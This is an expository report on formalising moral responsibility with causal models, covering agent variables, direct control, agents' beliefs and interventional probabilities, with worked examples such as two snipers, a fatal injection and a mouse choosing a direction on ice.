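# Agent variables in causal models: direct control, uncertainty about the model, and responsibility for outcomes

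## What is a causal model, and what does responsibility need from it?

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a situation depend on one another. It consists of variables, each of which can take several values, and equations that give the values of some variables in terms of others. The method goes back to the work of the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Social scientists made it a standard tool, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it the form that many philosophers now use. It appeals to them mainly because they can use the equations to calculate what would have happened if some part of the situation had been different.

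Judgements of responsibility depend on calculations of this kind. When people ask whether a driver is responsible for a death, they want to know what the driver did, whether that caused the death, and whether the driver could have foreseen it. Since the early 2000s, several authors have tried to restate these questions as conditions on causal models that are precise enough to check case by case. One example is enough to introduce the notation this requires.

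### Two snipers

Two assassins lie in wait as snipers. They fire, and both bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same instant. Either bullet alone would have killed. The philosopher Sander Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, takes this story from earlier work by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees and models it with three variables. A1 is 1 if the first sniper shoots and 0 if he does not. A2 does the same for the second sniper. V is 1 if the victim dies and 0 if the victim survives. One equation connects them:

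V = A1 ∨ A2

The symbol ∨ means "or", so V is 1 when at least one of A1 and A2 is 1. An equation like this, which gives the value of one variable in terms of others, is called a structural equation. Its equals sign works in only one direction. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare it to an assignment in a programming language, where the computer works out the right-hand side and stores the result in the variable on the left. If the victim dies of a stroke before anyone touches a trigger, V is 1, but we can't infer anything about A1 or A2 from that.

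The model also needs equations for whether the snipers shoot. Beckers, like most authors, leaves these out, but they are easy to supply. Let U1 stand for everything in the background that decides whether the first sniper shoots (his orders, his motives, his state of mind), and let U2 do the same for the second. Then A1 = U1 and A2 = U2. U1 and U2 are exogenous variables, which have no equations and take their values from outside the model. A1, A2 and V are endogenous variables, because an equation in the model determines the value of each. The model's signature is the list of all its variables and the values each can take. A causal model, M, consists of a signature and one equation for every endogenous variable.

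A context, written u, assigns a value to every exogenous variable. In the story both snipers are inclined to shoot, so u = (1, 1). A model M together with a context u is a causal setting, (M, u), which determines the value of every variable. Solving the equations in order gives A1 = 1, A2 = 1 and therefore V = 1, which means the victim dies.

This procedure works because the model is acyclic, meaning that no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables. If each sniper fired if and only if he saw the other fire, then A1 = A2 and A2 = A1. Either both would fire or neither would, and the context would not determine which. Halpern and Pearl point out that a modeller can always avoid such loops by attaching times to events, with one variable for what the first sniper does at noon and another for what he does a second later. The rest of this report, like nearly all work in this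 area, assumes acyclic models.

The equations are also deterministic, so the modeller represents chance and ignorance as uncertainty about the context. If a rifle sometimes jams, for example, they add an exogenous variable for jamming and leave its value uncertain.

### Changing one thing

Now suppose the first sniper had held his fire. To represent this, we replace the equation A1 = U1 with A1 = 0 and leave the other equations and the context unchanged. Such a replacement is called an intervention, and this one is written A1←0. Solving the equations again gives A1 = 0, then A2 = 1 (the second sniper still intends to shoot), then V = 0 ∨ 1 = 1, so the victim still dies.

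The standard way to write this result is "[A1←0] V=1 holds in (M, u)." In general, "[X←x] O=o holds in (M, u)" means that in model M, with background conditions u, O would have the value o if something set X to x. We test this by replacing the equation for X with X=x, keeping u fixed, solving the equations, and checking whether O=o. Many papers write "holds in" with the symbol ⊨ and put (M, u) first, as in (M, u) ⊨ [X←x] O=o. A formula without brackets, such as V=1, describes what is the case without any intervention.

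The brackets can contain more than one change. For example, [A1←0, A2←0] V=0 is true in the snipers' setting, meaning that the victim would have lived if neither sniper had fired. The effect of a single change depends on which of the four possible contexts holds.

| Context (U1, U2) | V with no intervention | V after A1←0 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

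Only when the first sniper is alone in shooting does his holding fire save the victim.

An intervention on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. Suppose both snipers fire, but a bodyguard pulls the victim behind a wall just in time. This is the intervention V←0, and it leaves A1 and A2 at 1. Someone who only heard that the victim had survived, and who trusted the original equations, would conclude that neither sniper had fired. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes the difference using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Intervening on a variable breaks the arrows that point into it, so its usual causes no longer affect it, but its own effects follow as before.

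The equations therefore contain more than the facts of the case. Suppose the victim wears armour, so that it takes two bullets to kill them. The equation becomes V = A1 ∧ A2, where ∧ means "and". In the context (1, 1), both snipers still shoot and the victim still dies, so every variable has the same value as before. But now [A1←0] V=0 holds, and either sniper could have saved the victim by not shooting. Halpern and Pearl draw the same contrast with two arsonists who drop matches in a forest. In one version a single match is enough to burn it down, and in the other it takes both.

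Someone has to choose a model's variables, and that choice limits what can count as a cause. In Halpern (2014), *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, only endogenous variables can be causes. The air in the snipers' lungs is not in the model, so it cannot count as a cause of the death, even though there would have been no shooting without it. Halpern considers this dependence on the model an advantage because it turns a vague disagreement about causes into a definite one about which model describes the situation better. That seems right, but it also means that the formalism cannot settle the disagreement.

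Conventions differ on whether an agent's act is an exogenous or endogenous variable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, any variable without a written equation is exogenous, so the snipers' shots would be exogenous. Halpern and Beckers treat acts as endogenous, even where they leave the equations for them unwritten, and they allow interventions only on endogenous variables. Their convention is better for this purpose, because a model can show what would have followed from a different act only if one can intervene on the act.

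### Responsible in what sense?

The word "responsibility" has several senses. One kind of responsibility comes with a role. A captain is responsible for everything that happens on the ship, and a parent for what a child does, whether or not they caused it. In a purely causal sense, a storm is responsible for a power cut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from the moral sense with the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that he is morally responsible for it.

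Beckers analyses responsibility for consequences, which a person has for a particular past outcome because of a particular act. On his account, nobody can be blameworthy for an outcome without being responsible for it, but blame also depends on other things, such as whether the outcome was bad, whether it was worse than what would otherwise have happened, and what the agent would have had to sacrifice to act differently. Praise also requires responsibility. Braham and van Hees give an example in which three walkers lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. No single walker was needed, just as no single sniper was, but each can still share responsibility for the rescue.

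(Halpern uses the words differently. His "degree of responsibility" measures causal contribution alone, and it is his "degree of blame" that takes the agent's beliefs into account. Readers who move between these papers should watch for this.)

### Three conditions

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, one about control and one about what the agent knew or believed. Where the question is about an outcome, and not just about the act, it is common to add a causal condition. Beckers puts the three together in a schema. An agent who performs the act A=a is responsible for the outcome O=o if:

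- the agent had control over A=a (the control condition);
- A=a caused O=o (the causal condition);
- the agent believed that some other act would have allowed them to avoid being responsible for O=o (the epistemic condition).

Each condition rules out responsibility in a different kind of case. Braham and van Hees give examples for their own version of the list in *Voids or Fragmentation*. You are not responsible for the mess you made while sleepwalking, because you lacked control. You are not responsible for President Kennedy's death if you had no part in it. A bank teller who could not have stopped a robbery is not responsible for it. Beckers adds the hotel guest who turns on a light and causes a short circuit. The guest controlled the switch and caused the damage, but did not know that leaving the switch alone would have prevented it.

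The sniper case shows that the schema still needs a definition of causation. Control is not in dispute, since each man chose to shoot. The obvious test for causation, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have failed to occur without the supposed cause. Neither shot passes, because [A1←0] V=1 and [A2←0] V=1 both hold. If the causal condition consisted only of this test, neither sniper would be responsible for the death. Hardly anyone accepts that. The definitions of causation that Beckers applies to the case disagree elsewhere, but they all count each shot as a cause.

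As Beckers acknowledges, the epistemic condition uses the word "responsible", so the schema is circular until someone replaces that word. One option is to replace it with a test of whether the agent could have made the outcome less likely. Another is to test whether the agent could have made it less likely that he himself would cause the outcome. These tests give different results for a sniper who is certain that his colleague will fire. He can avoid causing the death himself by not firing, even though he cannot improve the victim's chances of survival.

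### From games to causal models

The formal project grew out of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. He had observed that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009; published in *Mind* in 2012), Braham and van Hees thought that pessimism about such cases came from the lack of a proper formal analysis, and they set out to supply one.

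Under their "tri-partite analysis", a person is responsible for an outcome if and only if the person's conduct resulted from a suitably autonomous choice, the conduct was a causal factor in the outcome, and the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They trace this conception to the philosopher Joel Feinberg. To make it exact, they used game theory, which describes a situation by its players, each player's strategies and preferences, and a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of strategies. In their treatment of the snipers, the second sniper is determined to shoot whatever happens, so the first cannot save the victim. The first sniper is still responsible, because he could have avoided being a causal factor in the death.

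The word "reasonable" matters in Braham and van Hees's version. Suppose a driver hands over his car at gunpoint, and it is then used as the getaway vehicle in a bank robbery. He could have refused, which might have prevented that use of the car, but Braham and van Hees do not hold him responsible for the robbery because nobody could reasonably demand that he risk his life. Beckers's schema has no such clause. *Formalizing the Causal Conditions for Moral Responsibility* (Beckers 2019), an earlier set of lecture slides, lists the assumption that every alternative is acceptable among its simplifications.

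In those slides Beckers says that he kept the "skeleton" of their definition but moved it from game theory into causal models, mainly because their games go straight from strategies to outcomes. Such a game translates into a causal model with a single equation, which has the outcome on the left and everyone's strategies on the right. This is enough for the two snipers, whose model has that form, but it can't represent anything that happens between the strategies and the outcome.

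Braham and van Hees noticed a problem case for their own test. One assassin can poison the victim in the morning. A second plans to shoot the victim in the afternoon, but only if he sees no sign of poison. The first poisons the victim, so the second never fires. Yet the strategy "shoot only if there is no poison" guarantees the death by itself, so the second assassin counts as a cause under their test. They call this result counterintuitive and suggest describing such cases as games that unfold move by move, which Beckers allows might work. A causal model offers a simpler remedy. One variable represents the poisoning and another the shot, and an equation specifies that the shot occurs only if the poisoning does not. The shot variable then has the value 0, so there is no shot to count as a cause.

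The move also gave beliefs a larger role. Braham and van Hees assume that every player knows the rules of the game and the outcome of each combination of strategies, and is unsure only about what the others will do. In Beckers's 2019 version, the agent assigns probabilities to the contexts and has his own causal model, which has the same variables as the true one but may have different equations. He can therefore be wrong about how the variables affect one another as well as about what others will do.

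The three equations for the snipers contain none of this. They also don't distinguish A1, which a person decides, from V, which happens to the victim. Beckers therefore adds to the model a set D of agent variables, whose values the agent in question chooses directly. If the question is whether the first sniper is responsible, D contains only A1. A2 is also a choice, but someone else makes it, so for the first sniper it is part of the situation, like the wind.

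## Which variables are under an agent's direct control?

In his 2019 slides, Beckers describes the variables in D as those under the agent's "direct control". The first sniper directly controls whether he pulls the trigger, but not whether his bullet hits, since the rifle may jam. If the modeller adds a variable H1 for the hit and an exogenous variable J for a jam, the equation is H1 = A1 ∧ ¬J, where ¬ means "not". D includes A1 but not H1, because the sniper can affect H1 only through A1.

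A mistake about which variables an agent directly controls can change whether the agent counts as responsible. Under the 2019 definition, an agent who chose the outcome itself is responsible for it, and the causal and epistemic conditions matter only when the agent did not choose it. If someone put V, the victim's death, in D, the sniper would be responsible for the death regardless of what he caused or believed.

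The 2019 version also makes D part of the signature, which the agent's own model shares with the true one. So agents can't be wrong about which variables they directly control or what values they can choose. Suppose a driver doesn't know that her brakes have failed and thinks she can choose whether the car stops. To represent her mistake, the modeller has to put pressing the pedal in D and let her be wrong about the equation that relates pressing the pedal to whether the car stops.

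### What determines the act?

In the snipers' model, the context determined whether the first sniper shot, through the equation A1 = U1. In Beckers's 2019 definition, the agent's choice instead replaces the equation of every variable in D, and the actual story is what follows from the model with D←d in context u. If the sniper chooses to shoot, A1 is 1 even in a context where U1 is 0.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) uses causal models with one special endogenous variable, the action variable A, whose values are the actions open to the agent. An exogenous variable, part of the context, determines what the agent actually does, and interventions on A show what the other actions would have led to. In the paper's trolley example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the agent pulls a lever that diverts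 it towards one. A is 1 if the agent pulls the lever, O1 = 1 − A is 1 if the five die, and O2 = A is 1 if the one dies.

The two treatments give every variable the same value as long as the context matches the choice, but they differ over what a context contains. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, it includes the agent's own act, so a probability over contexts is also a probability over what the agent will do. In the 2019 treatment, it effectively includes only the rest of the situation. That suits an agent who is deciding and doesn't need a probability for his own decision. But it also cuts the choice off from its causes, and real choices may not be like that. Beckers doesn't always treat choices this way himself. In one example from the same slides, the context makes a man give an injection, and by 2023 Beckers has replaced D with a single action variable whose value comes from the context.

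A single action variable is enough for one agent. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) models several agents, so it uses a set of action variables and a function that assigns each variable to an agent. For example, a committee of five has variables A1 to A5, each with the values "yes" and "no", and the function assigns each variable to the member who casts that vote. This function covers every agent, while Beckers's D describes only the person whose responsibility is in question. However, D can have several members, so a sniper could choose both whether to shoot and whether to shout a warning. Friedenberg and Halpern allow each agent only one action.

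Another tradition starts from influence diagrams, which are drawings of decision problems with separate symbols for decisions, chance events and goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a version called a causal game, in which decision variables have no equations. The arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when making it. The agent picks a decision rule, which maps that information to an act, and adding the rule turns the game into an ordinary causal model.

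*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) lists the actions available to an agent instead of marking the variables it controls. An action is an intervention together with a set of variables that the agent observes afterwards. The agent may be unable to intervene on some endogenous variables. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and local people start breeding cobras to collect it. The governor could set the bounty but not the number of snakes. A list of actions can also restrict which values the agent can give a variable. For example, it might let a guard set off an alarm but not silence it. D cannot express this restriction, because anyone who controls a variable in D can give it any of its values.

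| Work | How it marks the agent's choices | What determines the act |
|---|---|---|
| Beckers, 2019 version | a set D of agent variables | the choice, which replaces the equation |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | one action variable | the context |
| Friedenberg and Halpern | a set of action variables, each assigned to an agent | the context |
| Kenton and colleagues | decision variables without equations | a decision rule that the agent picks |
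| Halpern and colleagues | a list of available actions | the intervention that the agent carries out |

### Acts and strategies

Braham and van Hees have each player choose a strategy instead of an act. A strategy is a plan for every situation the player might face. In their poisoning case, the second assassin has four: always shoot, never shoot, shoot only if the victim has taken poison, and shoot only if the victim has not. He adopts the last, which is a cause of the death under their test.

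This verdict sounds wrong, and it also conflicts with Braham and van Hees's own account of causes. They hold that causes are events, specifically "the enactment of strategies". The second assassin looked at the victim, saw the signs of poison and left. His strategy also covers what he would have done if there had been no signs, but none of that happened. Only the whole plan, including this hypothetical part, guarantees the death. A conditional plan is not an event, so by their own standard it can't be a cause. Adopting the plan was an event, but it didn't lead to the death, which came from poison that someone else had given. Braham and van Hees accept that their test is convincing only for actions that players actually performed.

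A further, practical difficulty is that strategies may not be observable, as *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) points out in discussing a related family of definitions. Investigators can find out that a man did not fire, but it is much harder to establish what he would have done with a healthy victim in his sights.

Using acts also has a drawback. Let S be 1 if the second assassin shoots, and put S in his set D. When he decides not to shoot, his choice replaces the equation for S with S = 0, and the resulting model no longer shows that he would have shot a victim who had not taken poison. That fact may not affect whether he is responsible for this death, but it does affect what we think of him. Causal games avoid this problem because they represent the decision rule and the act separately.

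### How many options?

The values an agent variable can take also matter. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent intends an action only if the action variable has at least two possible values and the agent expects the action to turn out at least as well as any other. A person with epilepsy does not intend a seizure, because nothing else is possible.

The number of options affects blame in the same way. The measure of blameworthiness compares the probability of the outcome under the agent's act with its probability under each alternative. If the model includes no alternatives, the agent gets no blame, so a modeller can excuse any agent by leaving the alternatives out.

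According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whether someone with a gun to his head intends to comply depends on how we model his possible actions. He does not intend it if compliance is the only possible action, but he does if he could also choose to die. In the second model he can still escape most of the blame, because they multiply blameworthiness by (N − c)/N, where c is the extra cost of the alternative and N is a number, larger than any of the costs, that sets how much cost matters. For example, if Braham and van Hees's driver makes the robbery certain by handing over his car, and would have prevented it by refusing, his blameworthiness before this reduction is 1. If N is 100 and refusing has an extra cost of 95, it falls to 1 × 5/100 = 0.05.

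Braham and van Hees excuse the driver because he has no reasonable alternative, but they still regard giving in to a threat as an autonomous choice, since he is only doing what is best for him. Keeping the alternative in the model, marked as either harmful to the driver or unreasonable, seems better than deleting it. A threat of death excuses more than a threat of a slap, and a model with only one option can't represent that difference.

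Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also discuss a case from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A climber knows that he can save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. They argue that he had no alternative when he let go, so he did not intend it, even if he would have let go intentionally at that moment had he stayed calm.

The verdict is right, but the explanation is weak. We aren't told that the climber lacked the strength to hold on. We exclude holding on from the range of A because we already accept that he let go by accident, so the range gives no independent support for that judgement.

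### Is control just an assumption?

The same worry applies to agent variables in general. Philosophers who write about the control condition ask what sort of control a person needs to be responsible, and whether anyone could have it if all our acts follow from earlier causes. None of these formal definitions is meant to answer those questions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents always have choices. Braham and van Hees assume a little more, namely that agents can reflect on their beliefs and desires, make plans and exercise some control over what they do, but they do not analyse these capacities. Beckers (2019) writes that "we simply accept" that the agent chooses "in some way or other".

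In his 2023 paper on AI systems, Beckers gives the condition a more modest reading: an AI system controls any action that results from its program running correctly. He wants a minimal notion of agency that fits current systems. This reading rules out an output caused by a damaged chip, much as we would rule out a seizure in a person. But a working pocket calculator also controls its display by this standard. It is also unclear whether a program runs correctly when it does exactly what its code specifies but not what its programmers intended. The reading is harmless as long as the causal and epistemic conditions separate responsible agents from the rest, but it does not answer the philosophers' question.

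An equation can be tested, so the assumption of direct control can't be defended just by pointing out that modellers also have to assume their equations. If V = A1 ∨ A2 is correct, then stopping both snipers will save the victim, and stopping only one will not. Marking A1 as an agent variable adds no such prediction. Two models with the same equations predict the same result for every possible intervention, even if one has A1 in D and the other has V in D. So the charge that these definitions stipulate control is fair, unless an experiment could distinguish decisions from other variables.

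### A test for decisions

Kenton and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent in this sense, because it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

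Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse makes a choice C to go left or right. The floor is icy, so its final position X matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. G is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese.

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by going right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there. The probability is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Choosing left gives 0.3. The best choice changes if either p or q does:

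| p (no slip) | q (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Kenton and colleagues describe such changes by adding a mechanism node for each variable, which represents how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of G is q, and the mechanism of C is the mouse's decision rule. Changing a mechanism means changing it for every trial, so that the mouse can learn about the change. If the cheese were moved only once, after the mouse had settled on a rule, we couldn't tell whether the rule adapts.

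The experimenter first looks for arrows between mechanisms by holding all but two fixed, changing one of the two, and checking whether the other changes. When q drops from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse switches from right to left, so there is an arrow from the mechanism of G to the mechanism of C. Changing p also makes the mouse switch, so there is an arrow from the mechanism of X to the mechanism of C as well. Changing q does not affect how slippery the ice is, so there is no arrow from the mechanism of G to the mechanism of X.

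The next step is to find out what the mouse is adapting for. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow terminal if it passes two tests. For the arrow from G to C, the tests work as follows.

- The mouse must still respond to changes in q when G has no further effects. G has none in this model, so the arrow passes. The mouse wants the cheese for its own sake.
- The mouse must stop responding when its choice has no effects. Suppose the experimenter puts the mouse on a square regardless of what it chose. The choice now makes no difference, so the mouse has no reason to change it when q changes. The arrow passes again.

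The arrow from X to C fails the first test because the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop caring how slippery the ice is.

A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a goal if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. So C is a decision, G is a goal and X is neither. The experimenter did not have to assume these roles in advance.

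Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure always gives the right answer under certain assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms and that only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing into them. The second assumption rules out false positives by definition, so the proof cannot show that everything that adapts in this way is making a decision.

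Davidson's climber looks like a counterexample. If he had known that letting go would not save him, he would not have thought of doing it, would not have become upset, and would have held on. His grip therefore adapts to the effects of letting go, just as the mouse's choice adapts to the position of the cheese, but he let go by accident. The driver at gunpoint also passes the test, because he would have refused if refusing had been safe. That seems correct and fits the view that he made a choice under terrible conditions.

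The procedure can also fail to identify which agent makes a decision. When a human and a robot assistant share a goal, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent. This is a serious gap because judging responsibility requires a separate set D for each agent. In another of the paper's examples, one agent's choice directly affects only the other agent's payoff, and the procedure wrongly classifies that choice as a chance variable.

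Other results depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so by itself it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. The finished system does not adapt, but the training process does. On Beckers's reading, by contrast, the finished system controls its actions as long as its program runs correctly. Someone who wants to hold an AI system responsible will prefer his reading, while someone who applies the adaptation test will look to whoever trained it.

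Whether a variable is under an agent's direct control also depends on which other variables the model includes. If the modeller leaves C out of the mouse's model, the procedure labels X, the mouse's position, as the decision. A variable is under direct control if no other variable in the model comes between it and the agent's choice, and a more detailed model might add such a variable.

### Agents made of agents

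If the level of detail affects what counts as a decision, a group might be an agent in a coarse model even though a finer model shows only its members. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) works out when this is legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues define something as an agent with a certain goal if it responds rationally to that goal whatever the other mechanisms are. They point out that this definition is too easy to satisfy, since even a rock is a perfectly rational agent if every possible outcome satisfies its goal equally well. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in response to some change elsewhere.

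Jørgensen and colleagues accept a coarse model if it correctly predicts the results of interventions on the finer one. They apply this test to a common design for learning systems, in which an "actor" picks actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor tries to get a high score, and the critic tries to make its scores match the true reward. Neither aims to maximise the reward, but the pair seems to. Kenton and colleagues had suggested drawing the two as a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this coarser model is valid and that its single decision maximises the reward.

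They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own goal. As a baseline, they predicted that the levels would not change. Compared with this baseline, treating countries as agents reduced the error by 88.6 per cent when each country took the median vote, and by 95 per cent under a more elaborate rule, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. It increased the error by 9.3 per cent when a randomly chosen citizen decided for the whole country.

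So whether a country's pollution level belongs in the country's set D can depend on how its citizens vote. Each citizen's own set would contain only that citizen's vote. But this is a result about prediction, and Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency. A country could be easy to predict as a single agent without being the kind of thing that can deserve blame. If it does deserve blame, someone still has to work out each citizen's share.

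## How does a choice give each outcome a probability?

Once we know which variables an agent controls, we know what the agent could have done. To judge the agent, we also need to know what each option would have led to and what the agent expected it to lead to. Beckers (2019) puts these together in a responsibility setting, which has three parts:

- an objective causal setting (M, u), which is the true model with the true context;
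- a subjective model (M_A, Pr), which is the causal model the agent believes in (with the same signature as M), together with the agent's probabilities over contexts;
- the agent's choice D←d, where d gives a value to every variable in D.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner specify that Pr describes what the agent believed before acting, and Beckers adopts this in his 2023 paper. Otherwise, an agent who learned of a danger only by causing harm would appear to have known about it beforehand.

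### Jones and the syringe

In Beckers's example Injection, Jones is standing next to a hospital bed with a syringe of medicine. The patient is allergic to the medicine, and Jones knows that injecting it would be fatal. He doesn't know that the patient is about to die of a rare disease. The medicine treats that disease, but the allergic reaction would kill the patient anyway. Jones dislikes the patient, so he injects the medicine, and the patient dies of the reaction.

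Beckers's Jones is certain of everything he believes, so his probabilities are all 0 or 1. To give him some doubts, we can add two exogenous variables, Allergy and Disease, which are 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. The endogenous variables are Inject, Reaction and Death, and D contains only Inject. The equations are:

Reaction = Inject ∧ Allergy

Death = Reaction ∨ (Disease ∧ ¬Inject)

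The patient has a reaction if Jones injects the medicine and the patient is allergic. The patient dies if there is a reaction, or if the patient has the disease and Jones doesn't inject. Suppose Jones thinks the allergy has probability 0.9, the disease has probability 0.2, and the two are independent. Suppose also that he believes the correct equations, so M_A = M.

### Adding up the contexts

We start by giving each context a probability. Jones considers the two conditions independent, so his probability that the patient has both is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. We then solve the equations twice in each context, once with Inject set to 1 and once with Inject set to 0. In the context where the patient has the allergy but not the disease, for example, Inject←1 gives Reaction = 1 and Death = 1, while Inject←0 gives Reaction = 0 and Death = 0.

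| Allergy | Disease | Weight | Death if Jones injects | Death if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

For each choice, the probability of death is the sum of the weights of the contexts in which the patient dies. That is 0.18 + 0.72 = 0.9 if Jones injects and 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2 if he does not.

The general formula is:

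Pr(O=o | [D←d]) = the sum of Pr(u) over all contexts u such that [D←d] O=o holds in (M_A, u)

This is the interventional probability of O=o under the choice d, which other authors write in Pearl's "do" notation as P(o | do(d)). Halpern and Pearl, citing earlier work by Balke and Pearl, mention the underlying idea that a probability over contexts is enough to make sense of statements about how likely something would be if a variable had a different value.

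The formula works because an acyclic model gives exactly one outcome for each combination of context and choice, so the probabilities of the possible outcomes of a single choice add up to 1. If Jones injects, the patient dies with probability 0.9 and survives with probability 0.1. Probabilities under different choices don't have to add up to 1. The probability of death is 0.9 if Jones injects and 0.2 if Jones doesn't, and these can add up to 1.1 because Jones can't do both.

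The weights are the same in both calculations because Jones can't give the patient an allergy by injecting, and no intervention in the model changes an exogenous variable. Learning that someone has given an injection is different, because it might be evidence about the patient's health.

The same method works when D has several members. Suppose Jones can also press an alarm, which brings a doctor in time to stop any reaction. D is now {Inject, Alarm}, and the equation for death becomes Death = (Reaction ∧ ¬Alarm) ∨ (Disease ∧ ¬Inject). If Jones injects without pressing the alarm, the probability of death is still 0.9. If he doesn't inject, it is 0.2 with or without the alarm. His safest option, which we would miss if we left Alarm out of D, is to inject and press the alarm. The probability of death is then 0, because the medicine cures the disease and the doctor stops any reaction.

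### What Jones believed and what was true

By Jones's probabilities, injecting raises the probability of death by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The patient actually has both the allergy and the disease, which is the first row of the table, and dies whatever Jones does, so the real difference is 1 − 1 = 0.

In any one context, the difference between two choices can only be 1, 0 or −1. The believed difference is an average of these, weighted by the agent's probabilities:

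0.18 × 0 + 0.72 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) + 0.08 × 0 = 0.7

The negative term comes from the context in which the patient has the disease but no allergy, so the injection would save them. Jones's equations are right and he gives the true context a probability of 0.18, so his beliefs contain no outright mistake, but he doesn't know which context he is in.

Beckers's guiding idea is that someone is responsible for an outcome if they tried to produce it and succeeded. Trying means choosing on the basis of expectations, so we use the subjective model to judge whether Jones tried. We use the objective setting to establish what happened and whether he succeeded. If we used the real difference to judge what Jones was trying to do, we would have to say that he expected the injection to make no difference. His probabilities also can't describe what happened, because they give the patient's death only a 90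 per cent chance, and the patient did die.

We can see what the subjective model adds by keeping the facts fixed and changing the beliefs. Suppose a nurse, rather than Jones, gives the same patient the same injection. She has read the patient's notes, which mention the disease but not the allergy, so she assigns probability 0.95 to the disease and 0.01 to the allergy. By her probabilities, the patient dies with probability 0.01 if she injects and 0.95 if she doesn't. The objective setting and the choice are the same as in Jones's case, and the patient dies of the same reaction. Her responsibility setting differs from Jones's only in her beliefs.

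If Jones has the same beliefs but the patient has neither condition, the injection is harmless and the patient lives. The believed difference is still 0.7, but there is no death for Jones to be responsible for. We might still blame him for the attempt, as Beckers does in a similar case where a sniper's bullet reaches a victim who is already dead.

In the actual story, the patient dies. The patient was about to die anyway, so whether the injection caused the death depends on the definition of causation.

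Beckers's original version puts Jones's ignorance in the equations instead. The true equations are Reaction = Inject and Death = Reaction ∨ ¬Inject, while Jones believes that Death = Reaction. In the version with two extra variables, the equations reduce to the true ones if Allergy and Disease are both 1, and to the ones Jones believes if Allergy is 1 and Disease is 0. This illustrates Halpern's remark that a modeller can always represent uncertainty about equations as uncertainty about the context. If Jones is certain that the patient has the allergy and not the disease, his probability of death is 1 if he injects and 0 if he doesn't, as in Beckers's original version.

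### Which outcome?

The formula assigns a probability to an outcome, so the difference an act makes depends on which outcome we ask about. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, six people die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them still die, but the sixth dies with probability 0.2. Doing nothing makes no difference to the five deaths, since 1 − 1 = 0, but raises the probability of the sixth by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. So the agent may be to blame for the sixth death but not for the other five, even though all six followed a single decision.

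The description of the outcome also matters for Jones. Suppose the outcome is death from an allergic reaction instead of death from any cause. Its probability is 0.9 if he injects and 0 if he doesn't, so the believed difference rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The real difference rises from 0 to 1, because the patient died of the reaction with the injection and would have died of the disease without it.

A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could therefore agree on every equation and probability and still report different numbers. Beckers sets this problem aside by assuming that everyone describes events in the same way and agrees on which are relevant. That is reasonable for a first version of a theory, but people argue about both points in real cases.

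### The probability of causing the death

The formula also applies to the statement that the choice caused the outcome. In each context, we set D to d, solve the equations, and check whether D=d caused O=o under a given definition of causation. We then add up the weights of the contexts in which it did. In Beckers's 2023 paper, this sum is the agent's probability that an act would cause the outcome if the agent performed it.

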